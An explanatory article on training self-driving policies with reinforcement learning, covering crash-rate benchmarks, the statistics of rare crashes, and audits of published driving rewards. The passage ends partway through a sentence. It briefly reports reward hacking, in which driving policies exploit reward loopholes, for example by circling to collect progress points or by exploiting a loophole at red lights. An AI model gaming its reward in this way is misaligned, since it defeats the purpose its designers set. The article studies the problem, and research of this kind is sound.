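# Training self-driving policies to a crash limit: reinforcement learning, collision constraints and the gap between simulated and real-road safety evidence

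## What is a failure budget, and how small is it for driving?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts and receives a score, and a training algorithm adjusts the program so that high scores become more common. Researchers have trained programs this way to play board games, control robot hands and drive. The method fits driving awkwardly because training raises an average score, while road safety depends mostly on crashes, which are so rare that they barely affect the average. A failure budget is the highest rate or probability of failure, usually of collision, that the people responsible for a car will accept.

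### The vocabulary of one left turn

When a car is waiting to turn left across traffic, the *state* is the situation at that instant, including the car's position and speed, the oncoming vehicles and the colour of the light. An *action* is what the car does next, usually some amount of steering and acceleration. The *policy* is the function, in practice a neural network, that maps what the car observes to an action. After each action the policy receives a *reward*, a number that might be slightly positive for progress towards the destination and strongly negative for hitting something. An *episode* is one drive from start to finish, whether it ends at the destination or in a collision.

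Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, write that total as

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here π is the policy, r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a discount factor, normally just under 1, that makes later rewards count for less. E is the average over all the drives that could occur under the policy. A crash appears in this formula as one low reward in one drive among a great many.

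In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a policy of this kind in their simulator, Gigaflow. The network receives the sizes, positions and velocities of nearby road users, along with points that mark lanes, road edges, stop lines and traffic lights. It earns reward for reaching a goal and keeping to the lane, and loses reward for colliding, running red lights or stop signs, and accelerating harshly.

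Their training record also shows why programs that learn from their crashes are trained mostly in simulators. In one test, an obstruction squeezed several highway lanes into one. After 10⁸ training steps, the cars left their lanes and crashed. They did not all get through reliably until 10¹¹ steps. Simulation is also cheap. One machine with eight graphics processors simulated 7.2 million km of driving an hour, at a cost of under $5 per million km.

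### What counts as a failure

A failure budget is meaningless without a definition of failure, and the choice of definition can change the budget by a factor of thousands. *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2023) uses seven definitions: any property damage or injury, a police report, a reported injury, a towed vehicle, a deployed airbag, a suspected serious injury or worse, and a death.

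The latest full year of US data for the official crash categories is 2024. *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026), from the federal road-safety agency NHTSA, reports 6.18 million police-reported crashes over 3,294 billion vehicle miles. Of these crashes, 1.68 million injured someone without killing anyone, and 36,297 were fatal. That is one police-reported crash per 858,000 km, one injury crash per 3.2 million km and one fatal crash per 146 million km. The death rate was 1.19 per 100 million miles. It has since fallen to 1.10 for 2025 and 1.02 for the first half of 2026, according to Potter (2026), in *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History*. Comparing those last two figures slightly overstates the decline, because the rate for the first half of 2025 was also lower than the rate for the full year.

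National averages hide large local differences in human crash rates. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, publishes benchmark crash rates for human drivers in the places where it operates. For crashes with a serious injury or worse, the benchmark is 0.43 per million miles in San Francisco and 0.10 in Phoenix, so human drivers in San Francisco would use up the same failure budget about four times as fast.

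Fault is separate from severity. A driver can be hit from behind without causing the crash, so a developer might reasonably want a budget that covers only the crashes its own car causes. Good figures for how often human drivers cause crashes are scarce. *Human Ridehail Crash Rate Benchmark*, from General Motors' former robotaxi company Cruise, gives one crash with "primary contribution" per 30,829 miles (49,600 km) for ride-hailing drivers in San Francisco. Cruise calculated this by halving the overall crash rate, assuming that a typical crash involves two vehicles and one main culprit. The estimate is coarse, as Cruise acknowledged.

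### Why two human crash rates differ by a factor of 33

To put their simulated results in context, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite human averages of about 829,000 km per police-reported crash in the United States and as little as 24,800 km per crash in San Francisco. Anyone setting a budget at "human level" has to choose between figures like these, and so needs to know what each one measures.

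The first comes from Stewart (2023), in *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2021*, an NHTSA report. Dividing 3,140 billion vehicle miles by 6.10 million police-reported crashes gives about 515,000 miles (829,000 km) per crash.

The second comes from a study by the University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute (UMTRI), General Motors, Cruise and Virginia Tech's transportation institute. Between 2016 and 2018 they recorded 5.6 million miles of human ride-hail driving in San Francisco, excluding the faster roads, in cars fitted with crash-detecting instruments. Cruise reports the result as one crash per 15,414 miles (24,800 km). UMTRI's *Groundbreaking new approach to generating human-driver benchmarks* (2023) gives two reasons for a separate study: national data contain only the more damaging crashes, and mileage statistics lack detail on where people drove. These are fair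 reasons, but Cruise stood to benefit from a higher human crash rate because it intended to judge its own fleet against the result. Cruise also built the statistical model that combined the two sets of recordings and corrected for crashes that either one had missed.

Most of the gap between the two figures can be taken apart step by step, using benchmark rates that Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks*, tabulate. (The authors of both benchmark papers work for Waymo, though they draw on public crash records.)

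| What the rate counts | Km per event | Rate rises by |
|---|---|---|
| Police-reported crashes, all US roads, 2021 | 829,000 | |
| Vehicles in those crashes | about 468,000 | 1.8 times |
| The same, passenger vehicles on surface streets, 2022 | 393,000 | 1.2 times |
| The same, San Francisco only | 275,000 | 1.4 times |
| Adding an estimate of unreported crashes | 153,000 | 1.8 times |
| Contacts that instruments detected on San Francisco ride-hail cars | 24,800 | 6.2 times |

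The national count treats a collision between two cars as one crash, but the total distance includes both cars' miles. According to the National Safety Council, the 6.18 million police-reported crashes of 2024 involved 10.9 million vehicles, or 1.77 per crash. The average driver is therefore in a crash more often than once per 829,000 km. A policy drives one car, so anyone who limits it to one crash per 829,000 km of its own driving is asking it to be nearly twice as safe as the average driver, probably without meaning to. Scanlon and colleagues list mixing per-crash and per-vehicle rates first among the challenges in building such benchmarks.

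Underreporting accounts for more of the gap. About 60% of damage-only crashes and 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police, according to the federal estimate that both Waymo papers use. San Francisco's records seem even less complete. California does not require police forces to send damage-only crashes to the state database. In Kusano and colleagues' figures, roughly two thirds of the city's police-reported crashes involve an injury, compared with under a third in Phoenix. Dense streets with many pedestrians may explain part of that difference, and missing minor crashes probably explain much of the rest. If so, the 275,000 km figure makes San Francisco look safer than it is.

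The last step is the largest and the least understood. Instruments record bumps that no driver would report. An older nationwide study of privately owned cars with cameras and sensors found 20.2 crashes per million miles, about twice the national estimate that corrects for underreporting. The San Francisco rate of 64.9 per million miles is about three times as high as the rate in that study, plausibly because ride-hailing in a dense city involves constant stopping at the kerb. Most of these contacts were slight. Cruise counted only 66 crashes with a meaningful risk of injury in the whole 5.6 million miles, or one per 137,000 km.

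So the two figures are consistent. The San Francisco figure is closer to what a simulator counts, because a simulator records every contact, while the national figure is closer to what most people mean by a crash.

### From kilometres to decisions

At 50 km/h a car takes 72 seconds to cover a kilometre, so a policy that chooses an action ten times a second makes 720 decisions per kilometre. Over 829,000 km this comes to about 6 × 10⁸ decisions. A policy with that budget is therefore allowed, on average, one crash in 600 million decisions, a probability of about 1.7 × 10⁻⁹ per decision.

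The speed and decision rate are assumptions, but the result is not very sensitive to them. Gigaflow's simulated cars averaged about 20 km/h and made roughly three decisions a second, or 1.6 m of road per decision, compared with 1.4 m in the example. With those figures, the budget is one crash in about 5 × 10⁸ decisions.

This per-decision number is an average, not the risk of any particular action. Nearly all decisions on an empty straight road carry negligible risk, while a few seconds of a left turn may carry most of the risk of the trip. Crashes also tend to result from a series of decisions. The average is still useful for showing how rarely crashes would appear in training data. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues update their network on batches of 256,000 decisions, so a policy that exactly met the 829,000 km budget would crash about once every 2,300 batches.

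### How much driving would demonstrate it

If a car drives a long way without crashing, we can estimate an upper limit on its crash rate. If each trial fails independently with probability p, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives very nearly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996. Zero failures in n trials therefore show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is no higher than about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

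Inverting the rule gives the length of the test. To show a rate of one crash per 829,000 km, a car needs to drive about 2.5 million km without a crash, which at 50 km/h takes nearly six years of continuous driving for one car or three weeks for a hundred. If there is one crash during the test, the required distance rises to about 3.9 million km. Even a policy that crashes at half the permitted rate has only a 22% chance of driving 2.5 million km without a crash, and one that crashes at a tenth of the permitted rate still fails about a quarter of the time.

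| Failure | Km per event (human) | Decisions per event | Failure-free km needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any contact, San Francisco ride-hail | 24,800 | 1.8 × 10⁷ | 74,000 |
| The same, assuming fault in half | 49,600 | 3.6 × 10⁷ | 149,000 |
| Contact with meaningful injury risk, same fleet | 137,000 | 9.9 × 10⁷ | 410,000 |
| Police-reported crash, US, 2021 | 829,000 | 6.0 × 10⁸ | 2.5 million |
| Injury crash, US, 2024 | 3.2 million | 2.3 × 10⁹ | 9.5 million |
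| Fatal crash, US, 2024 | 146 million | 1.1 × 10¹¹ | 440 million |

The three national rows count crashes. For one driver's involvement the distances shrink by a factor of between 1.5 and 1.8.

The best-known calculation of this kind, in Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (RAND Corporation, 2016), uses the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet would need to drive 275 million miles (443 million km) without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. This would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

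That is the easy case because it assumes a perfect record. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating a fleet's death rate to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles and 400 years. Showing that a fleet is better than human drivers, if it is 20% better, would take 11 billion miles and about 500 years, allowing a 5% chance of a false positive and a 20% chance of missing the improvement. For police-reported crashes, the distances are 1.6 million miles for the perfect record, 51 million for the estimate and 65 million for the comparison with human drivers. The first of these agrees with the 2.5 million km above.

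Some of the assumptions make the task look easier than it is. The calculation treats the human rate as a known constant, although it is an estimate that changes from year to year. It also assumes that the fleet's own rate stays fixed for the whole test, but a developer who changes the software halfway through is, strictly speaking, testing a new driver. The assumed fleet size now makes the task look harder than it is. In 2016 a hundred cars was more than any known fleet, and Google's 55 had driven 1.3 million miles in six years. Driverless fleets have since grown enough to provide statistically useful records on the more common kinds of crash. The death rate has hardly changed, at 1.10 for 2025 against RAND's 1.09, so the 275-million-mile requirement still holds.

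### A price, an average limit and a rule for every drive

After choosing a failure budget, a designer still has to turn it into a requirement on the policy, which could take different forms.

With a collision penalty, the designer subtracts, say, 100 points from the reward for each crash, and the training algorithm balances that loss against everything else that earns points, such as arriving sooner. The designer sets no maximum crash rate. Training settles at the rate where further caution would lose more points than it saves, and the designer learns what that rate is by measuring it afterwards.

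A limit on average failures sets a maximum crash rate, such as one crash per 829,000 km, regardless of how much reward riskier driving would bring. The constrained Markov decision process formalizes this by tracking crashes separately from reward. Human crash statistics are also averages, so a budget based on them naturally takes this form. The limit does not restrict where failures occur, so a policy that crashed every time it met a certain unusual junction would still satisfy the limit if it met that junction rarely enough.

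A limit that must hold on every drive allows no such averaging. Kushwaha and colleagues give the example of a minimum distance to other road users that the car must keep at every time step, both during and after training. They note that learning algorithms struggle with hard constraints like this, and that engineers often enforce them outside the policy, with a safety filter that replaces dangerous actions. No policy could keep a rule against all contact, because another driver can always run into a car stopped at a red light. A workable rule has to cover the car's own conduct, such as the gap it leaves to the vehicle in front.

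## Can a large enough crash penalty keep a policy within the budget?

In *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016) worked out how large a crash penalty would need to be to keep a policy within the crash budget. They concluded that a penalty of that size would make training too noisy to work, and that safety rules belong outside the learned policy, in a planner with hard constraints.

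### How large the penalty has to be

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use overtaking as an example. A drive without a crash earns a total between −1 and 1, with more for a smooth overtake and less for staying stuck behind the slower car. A drive that ends in a crash earns −r. If crashes happen with probability p, they contribute −pr to the expected total. With p at one in a million and r at 1,000, that is a thousandth of a point, so a reckless policy will outscore a careful one if it completes slightly more overtakes. For crashes to matter, pr has to be large compared with the ordinary rewards, so r has to be much larger than 1/p. The researchers consider a p of about 10⁻⁹, which puts r well above a billion.

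A large enough crash penalty would keep the policy within the budget if training could find the policy with the highest expected reward. Suppose a cautious policy crashes with probability p₀. Rewards for ordinary driving run from −1 to 1, so the best policy can earn at most 2 points more from them than the cautious one does. Its extra crashes can therefore lose it at most 2 points, so with a crash penalty of r, it crashes with probability at most p₀ + 2/r. If p₀ is half the budget p, a penalty of 4/p is enough. But it is difficult to find the best policy from a sample of drives.

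### Why a large penalty makes training noisy

*Policy gradient* algorithms use a batch of drives to estimate which small change to the network would raise the average total reward, then make that change. The gradient is the direction and size of that change. The estimate weights each drive by its total reward, so it becomes noisy when the totals vary widely.

Lemma 3 of the 2016 paper puts a floor under that variation. Let R be the total reward of one drive. Its variance is E[R²] − (E[R])². Crashes alone contribute pr² to the first term, and the other drives cannot contribute less than zero. The average E[R] can be no further from zero than pr + (1 − p). So

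Var[R] ≥ pr² − (pr + 1 − p)²

When p is small and r is at least 1/p, the first term dominates and the variance is roughly pr². The standard deviation is then r√p and the expected penalty is rp, so the noise is 1/√p times the signal, and changing r does not improve that ratio.

If the crash probability per drive is p = 10⁻⁶ and the penalty per crash is r = 10⁷ points, the expected penalty is 10 points per drive. The variance is about 10⁸, so the standard deviation is about 10,000 points. Averaging over n drives divides the standard deviation by √n, so estimating the mean return to within 1 point (one standard error) takes about 10⁸ drives. About 100 of those drives would end in a crash.

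Training uses far smaller batches. A batch of 1,000 drives has about a 0.1% chance of including a crash. In about 999 batches out of 1,000, the estimated penalty is therefore zero, and training pushes the policy towards bolder driving because it earns more points. In the remaining batch, the estimated penalty is 10,000 points per drive, a thousand times its true value.

Dividing every reward by ten million would make the numbers smaller, but a smooth overtake would then be worth only a ten-millionth of a point. A standard remedy for noisy gradients is to subtract a *baseline*, an estimate of the expected return, from each drive's total, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that the baseline would be just as hard to estimate. *Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports that, when a network was trained to turn left at a T-junction, larger penalties produced larger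 gradients that could disrupt learning, which limited how high the penalty could be set.

In the 2016 paper's test scenario, a merge between two streams of traffic, a drive took 25 seconds and covered 400 metres. At that length, one crash in a million drives is one per 400,000 km, close to the rate at which US drivers are involved in police-reported crashes, and 10⁸ drives come to 40 million km. Gigaflow could simulate that distance on one machine in under six hours for less than $200, so measuring one finished policy this accurately is now cheap. But every training update changes the policy, and ten thousand updates, each with an equally accurate estimate, would take the same machine more than six years. Real training can use noisier estimates, since some of the errors cancel over many updates, but it still needs crashes to learn from.

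### The curse of rarity

Learning from crash penalties is one case of a wider problem that Liu and Feng (2024) named in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*. Dangerous situations are so rare among the many combinations of road, weather and behaviour that most driving data contain almost no information about them. A new policy crashes constantly and has plenty to learn from, but a safer policy produces fewer dangerous situations, so it has less to learn from as its crash rate approaches the budget. The problem also affects how well a system recognises objects and predicts what other road users will do. According to Liu and Feng, methods for rebalancing training data usually handle ratios below 1,000 to 1, while the imbalance in safety-critical perception often exceeds 1,000,000 to 1.

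One remedy is to learn only from the safety-critical samples, and Liu and Feng prove a theorem about when this works. Let Y be the gradient that one sample contributes for a single network parameter, and let ρ be the share of samples that are safety-critical. The ordinary estimate averages Y over all n samples. The alternative sets Y to zero for every normal sample and still divides by n.

The theorem's first condition is that the normal samples' contributions to the gradient average to zero, so they add only noise. The ordinary and critical-only estimates then both have the correct average, and discarding the normal samples cannot increase the variance. The second condition is that Y² has the same average in critical and normal samples. If μ is the true gradient, the critical-only estimate has a variance per sample of ρE[Y²] − μ². That is at most ρ(E[Y²] − μ²), or ρ times the ordinary variance.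 If one sample in a million is critical, the variance falls by a factor of at least a million.

Liu and Feng say the ordinary variance grows exponentially with rarity, but they measure rarity by the number of zeros in 1/ρ. They prove that the variance grows in proportion to 1/ρ.

Sample counts measure the saving better, because the true gradient also shrinks in proportion to ρ. To estimate it within a fixed percentage error, the ordinary method needs a number of samples proportional to 1/ρ², while the critical-only method needs a number proportional to 1/ρ. The saving is large when ρ is small, but finding the critical samples still requires collecting or simulating enough driving.

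Both conditions are hard to meet for a driving policy. A policy rewarded for progress and lane-keeping learns those skills from normal driving, so normal samples contribute to its gradient, and the first condition can hold at best for the part of the gradient that concerns crashes. The second condition conflicts with a heavy crash penalty. In the worked example, crashes contribute 10⁸ to the average squared return and all other drives together contribute at most 1, so discarding the other drives would remove almost none of the noise. Liu and Feng's theorem addresses the case where noise from ordinary driving hides a faint crash signal, but in Lemma 3 the noise comes from the crashes themselves. Liu and Feng add that neither condition has to hold exactly in practice, and that the second is most plausible early in training, when the network's parameters are still close to random.

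Someone also has to decide which samples count as critical. Liu and Feng (2022) warn in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, the preprint of the same work, that crashes alone may not be enough. The gradient depends on comparing failures with dangerous situations that the car handled well, so the critical set has to include near misses. A set that is too narrow introduces bias. For example, a car that approaches a blind junction too fast makes its mistake before any measure of imminent danger rises. If training discards that moment, the policy gets no training signal to slow down.

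Feng, Sun and colleagues, in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, tried the method on the reverse task. Their network controlled the eight vehicles nearest to a self-driving car and earned 20 points if the car crashed and nothing otherwise. Ordinary training on all the data was stuck from the start. Training on critical states alone, which left out 99.3% of the time steps, succeeded in raising the car's crash rate. This is good evidence for the theorem in a setting that suits it, because uneventful traffic earned no reward at all. (Gigaflow's training also discards uninformative decisions, using a technique called advantage filtering.)

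### Learning risk from pieces of a drive

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add a simpler objection. If a drive ends in a crash with probability p, it takes 1/p drives on average to see one. They present this as a lower bound for any algorithm that optimises expected reward, but it holds only for algorithms that learn about crashes solely from complete drives that end in one.

Many algorithms also learn a *value function*, which predicts the future reward from each state. *Temporal-difference learning* trains it to make each state's value match the immediate reward plus the average value of the possible next states. The predicted risk of a crash can then spread from the moment before it to much earlier moments, even if no single drive in the data passes through all of them.

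Suppose that a crash takes six escalations in a row, each with probability 1/10, so that p is again one in a million. With 900 observed attempts at each escalation, or 5,400 in all, we can estimate each probability to within about 10% and their product to within about 24%. Reaching the same accuracy by counting crashes would take about 17 million whole drives.

Cheng and Weare (2024), in *The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction*, study systems that move at random among n states, where estimates from whole episodes can need an amount of data that grows exponentially with n. They prove that a least-squares version of temporal-difference learning needs an amount that grows no faster than n³. The proof requires that the starting states cover the system fairly evenly, that reasonably likely steps connect the states, and that long jumps, such as a child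 running out from behind a parked van, are very improbable.

Driving data usually fail the requirement on starting states too. When Cheng and Weare drew the starting states from the system's ordinary long-run behaviour, the error grew exponentially again, and with 80 states the method usually produced no estimate. This happens because few drives reach the later stages. In the six-stage example, if every drive starts in normal conditions, the car reaches the sixth stage once in 100,000 drives, and multiplying the measured fractions just gives crashes divided by drives. The method needs fewer drives than counting crashes directly only if the simulator starts many of them partway to a crash.

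The proof also assumes a fixed policy and a finite list of states. In practice, the policy keeps changing and the value function is a neural network, which has errors. With a penalty of 10⁷, an error of one in a million in the estimated crash probability changes the estimated value by 10 points, several times the reward for a smooth overtake.

### Learning from near misses

Near misses are about a thousand times as common as crashes in simulated tests, according to University of Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars* (2026), an account of a study by Liu's group in *Nature Communications*. In the worked example, a batch of 1,000 drives would then contain about one near miss, while only one batch in a thousand would contain a crash. The group trained on both kinds of event and achieved a 90% improvement in safety performance at Mcity, the university's test track. If that means 90% fewer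 crashes, the crash rate fell by a factor of ten, but the university does not give the starting rate, so it is unclear how close the result comes to a human-level budget. Liu also describes a "seesaw problem", in which developers train on variations of one weakness and then another side of it, or a new weakness, appears.

Learning from near misses requires a way to score them. A common measure is time-to-collision, the time until two road users would hit each other if neither changed course or speed. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025), a position paper on crash prediction, argues for learning from crashes that did not happen and lists such measures as a way to assess each vehicle's risk second by second. These measures are still substitutes for crashes themselves, and a policy rewarded for a long time-to-collision learns to keep that number high, which does not always prevent crashes.

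In *Driving Beyond Privilege*, Khanzada and Kwon (2025) found that frequent rewards derived from lane position, time-to-collision and similar data made training in the driving simulator CARLA faster and more stable. But policies that learned directly from these rewards often did badly when the test was simply to finish a route or overtake without a collision. They therefore trained a teacher on the frequent rewards and passed only its model of how traffic evolves to a student, which learned its own policy from success and failure alone. The student's success rate was about 23% higher than the teacher's on unfamiliar lane-following routes and up to 27 times as high on unfamiliar overtaking routes. This method works when failures are common enough to learn from. At one failure in a million drives, a policy that learned from success and failure alone would again have too few failures to learn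 from.

### Making danger common

A simulator can also create dangerous situations deliberately. *ScenePilot* (2026) combines this with the other two methods. One network learns to create hazardous encounters, while another uses temporal differences to learn how much risk the self-driving car faces in them. Because collisions are sparse even then, the second network also receives a signal based on distance, so its output is a danger score that a designer cannot compare directly with a failure budget. The whole run takes 400,000 steps, equivalent to 1,600 of the 25-second drives above. At one crash per million drives, a run of that length in natural traffic would almost certainly include no crashes. Recent experiments tend to test methods for handling rare crashes at failure rates far above the budget, and direct measurements of training at one crash per million drives remain scarce.

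Staging dangerous events in simulation makes them too frequent. In the adversarial traffic that Feng and colleagues built for testing, crashes were about 20,000 times as common as in their model of natural traffic. Importance sampling corrects for this by weighting each event by the ratio of its natural probability to its simulated one. Without these weights, a policy learns to drive in adversarial traffic, where the right balance between caution and progress is different. The weights correct the average, but a few very large ones can make the estimate noisy again, and Liu and Feng warn that this variance can become severe in complex scenarios.

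The weights also depend on a good model of natural traffic. In *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism*, a simulated roundabout produced 1.25 × 10⁻⁴ crashes per km, compared with 1.21 × 10⁻⁴ at the real one, with a similar mix of crash types and severities. The match is impressive, but it comes from a single site with a crash about every 8,000 km. Records from one site provide much less evidence about crashes a hundred times rarer.

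Training on more dangerous scenarios does not reliably produce a safer driver either. *Lamarck's Driving School* (2026) trained the same initial policy on different mixes of scenarios, then ran each resulting policy through the same test. The policy trained on the most intense interactions accepted a narrow gap and hit another vehicle. The policy trained on the lightest traffic avoided the conflict but swerved off the road. A policy trained on another mix slowed early, steered smoothly and finished the test. The paper draws no causal conclusion about any single feature of the mixes.

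## How much crash risk do published driving rewards accept?

Anyone who has the formula for a reward can calculate how many crashes it tolerates without training a policy. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) did this for published research in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*. They reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving, including every one they could find at the leading robotics and machine-learning venues, and studied 10 of them closely. That sample looks small now, since *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) covers about 100 papers that use the CARLA simulator alone. But the same method works on any reward, including those published since.

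### Eight checks on a reward

Knox and colleagues developed eight checks for reward functions. They treat failing the checks on shaping, preferences, risk tolerance or loopholes as a flaw in the reward, and failing any of the other four as a warning.

*Reward shaping* means adding points for behaviour that usually accompanies good driving, such as keeping to the centre of the lane. It gives a policy something to learn from before it can complete a trip. But the policy may learn to do these things even when they are a bad idea. One reward in the audit deducted points for changing lanes, which discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian behaving unpredictably.

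Potential-based shaping is one safe way to shape a reward. The designer assigns a number to every state and adds the change in that number to the policy's reward at each step. Without discounting, these changes add up over a drive to the last state's number minus the first's. If every possible ending has the same number, shaping adds the same total to all drives from a given start, so it cannot change which policy is best. Knox and colleagues found shaping in 13 of the 19 publications. Eight of those were among the ten they studied closely, and none of the eight separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed whether it was safe.

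A loophole lets a policy earn reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose, which is also called reward hacking. The classic case is a car that drives in circles to collect the same progress points again and again. To test for a loophole, a designer takes a drive that contains some odd behaviour, edits it as little as possible to remove that behaviour, and scores both versions. If the original scores higher, the reward probably encourages the behaviour. Knox and colleagues saw no disastrous loopholes in the driving papers, perhaps because designers had already tuned them away. They did find a mild one, in a racing policy that hugged the middle of the track because its reward paid it to. (A self-play policy from Tartu has since exploited a loophole at red lights.)

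The four warning signs are quicker to explain:

- **Missing attributes.** If a reward leaves out passenger comfort, the policy has no reason to brake gently.
- **Redundant attributes.** A collision penalty and a repair-cost penalty count some of the same damage twice.
- **Trial-and-error design.** All eight research teams that described their process had adjusted the reward until the policy behaved acceptably. A reward tuned this way may suit only the algorithm and training time used during tuning.
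- **Incomplete description.** Only one of the ten papers fully specified its learning problem, so Knox and colleagues had to write to the authors of the other nine.

The checks on preferences and risk tolerance bear directly on crashes.

### A crash against a parked car

The preference test compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. Presumably all stakeholders would prefer the parked car, so a sound reward function should give it the higher total reward.

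Knox and colleagues could score only nine of the ten rewards because collisions appeared to be impossible in the tenth task. Seven of the nine gave the crash the higher total, or six of eight if we exclude a racing video game, where road-safety standards shouldn't apply. The table shows five of the nine.

| Task | Crash halfway | Parked | Trip completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving through a crowd | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |
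| Turning at an intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| CARLA's original driving task | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Driving round a roundabout | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Highway driving | 674 | 0 | 1,358 |

(The audit prints the first crash total as −515.71. The reward's own formula gives about −2,342, and only that value produces the results that the audit goes on to report.)

The reward for CARLA's original task gives one point per metre of progress. Under the audit's interpretation, it deducts 0.00002 points for a collision that does the maximum damage, which equals the reward for 0.02 millimetres of progress. It deducts 2 points, or 100,000 times as much, for leaving the lane completely. The roundabout reward deducts 10 points for a collision, which a car at the ideal speed regains in about a fifth of a second.

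To calculate these totals, Knox and colleagues usually assumed a 1 km trip where a paper gave no length, and they added up rewards without discounting, although nearly all the papers discount during training. They expect the qualitative results to hold under other reasonable assumptions, which is plausible given how wide the margins are.

### The break-even crash rate

Under the two rewards that passed the preference test, a car that is certain to crash should stay parked. How likely does a crash have to be before parking scores higher than driving?

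Suppose that a policy completes its trip with probability p and otherwise crashes halfway. Its expected total is p × G(trip) + (1 − p) × G(crash), where G is the total reward for each kind of drive. The *indifference point* is the value of p at which this equals G(parked). Rearranging gives

p / (1 − p) = [G(parked) − G(crash)] / [G(trip) − G(parked)]

The left-hand side, p/(1 − p), is the number of completed trips per crash. Each crash also adds half a trip, so the break-even distance per crash is the trip length multiplied by (p/(1 − p) + ½).

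For the intersection reward, the right-hand side is 9.1/1.8, or about five completed turns per crash. Each turn is about 20 metres long, so a policy that crashes once per 0.11 km scores the same as a parked car, and one that crashes less often scores better. The crowd reward reaches this break-even point at about 25 completed trips of 40 metres per crash, or one crash per 1.02 km.

Knox and colleagues compared these figures with human crash rates. They took the crash rate per kilometre of US drivers aged 16 and 17, the highest of any age group, and multiplied it by 37, a published estimate of how much a blood alcohol concentration of 0.08 or above raises the risk. None of the nine rewards required safer driving than this rough estimate for a drunk teenager. The strictest, the crowd reward, allowed about 2,000 times the teenager's crash rate. Its simulated car moved at roughly walking pace,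 so its crashes would be milder than most of the teenager's, but a factor of 2,000 is more than large enough to allow for that difference.

Suppose a simpler reward gives 10 points per kilometre driven, deducts 1,000 for a crash and gives nothing for parking. Driving then scores better than parking only if the car averages more than 100 km per crash. Raising that break-even distance to the national average of 829,000 km would take a penalty of about 8.3 million points, large enough to cause the noise in training that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warned about.

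The break-even rate shows how much crash risk the reward would allow if caution meant giving up a lot of progress or was hard to learn. It does not predict how often a trained policy will crash, because even a tiny penalty makes avoiding crashes worthwhile if the policy loses no progress by doing so.

### Policies that stand still

Knox and colleagues themselves raise a practical argument for lenient crash penalties. At 8.3 million points per crash, a policy early in training that crashes once per kilometre loses 8.3 million points for every 10 it earns. It would score higher by staying parked, as would any policy that crashes more than once per 829,000 km. Training would have to progress from very poor to roughly human-level driving through policies that all score worse than a stationary car. An algorithm that looks for small improvements is likely to settle on not moving.

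*DriveMind* (Wasif, Moore and colleagues, 2025) compares its own reward with 14 others in CARLA. Two of the 14 subtract a point for a collision and are otherwise zero. Policies trained on them averaged 0.37 and 0.43 km/h, covered about 5 and 15 metres per drive, and had a success rate of zero. Another reward, LORD, uses a model that compares images with text to penalise scenes that resemble a description such as "a collision is occurring". Its policy averaged 0.17 km/h. With a reward for speed added, the average rose to 18.9 km/h and the policy finished 67% of its routes without a collision.

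These policies stalled because their rewards gave no incentive to move, not because the penalty was too large. When a completed trip earns no more than parking, the denominator in the indifference formula is zero, and no crash rate above zero makes driving worthwhile. Penalty-only rewards are, in effect, the extreme case of the objection. Policies can also stall for other reasons, since one baseline rewarded progress and overtaking, deducted only 5 points per collision, and still averaged 1.25 km/h. A cleaner experiment would raise only the collision penalty and keep the rest of the reward fixed.

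Knox and colleagues propose setting the true reward to reflect a level of risk that would be acceptable on real roads, then starting training with a much smaller crash penalty and raising it as the policy improves. In the worked example, driving scores higher than parking as long as the penalty is below 10 points times the policy's current distance per crash in kilometres. The penalty could therefore pass 1,000 once the policy averages more than 100 km between crashes, but would reach 8.3 million only at 829,000 km. Because training ends on the true reward, the smaller early penalty does not change which policy is best. They also suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well. The audit did not test these proposals, and they do not address the shortage of crashes to learn from late in training.

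### Two rewards from 2026

Two recent methods start from policies that have already learned to drive by imitation. Stalling should be less of a concern for these methods, so they can use stricter penalties. Neither paper reports the preference or indifference tests, so the results below are new calculations from each paper's published settings.

*CRAFT* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes driving policies in CARLA. Its main reward gives up to 8 points per step for progress. The first collision subtracts 40 points, rising to 60 at 18 km/h and above, so a car making full progress makes up for the penalty in 5 to 7.5 steps. To compare manoeuvres, the method simulates each one for 20 steps of 0.1 seconds and adds up the rewards with a discount factor of 0.98. A manoeuvre that makes full progress throughout scores 133 points. If it ends in a crash at 18 km/h or more, the penalty is about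 41 points after discounting, which leaves 92. Standing still scores zero, less than the manoeuvre that crashes, so this reward fails the preference test.

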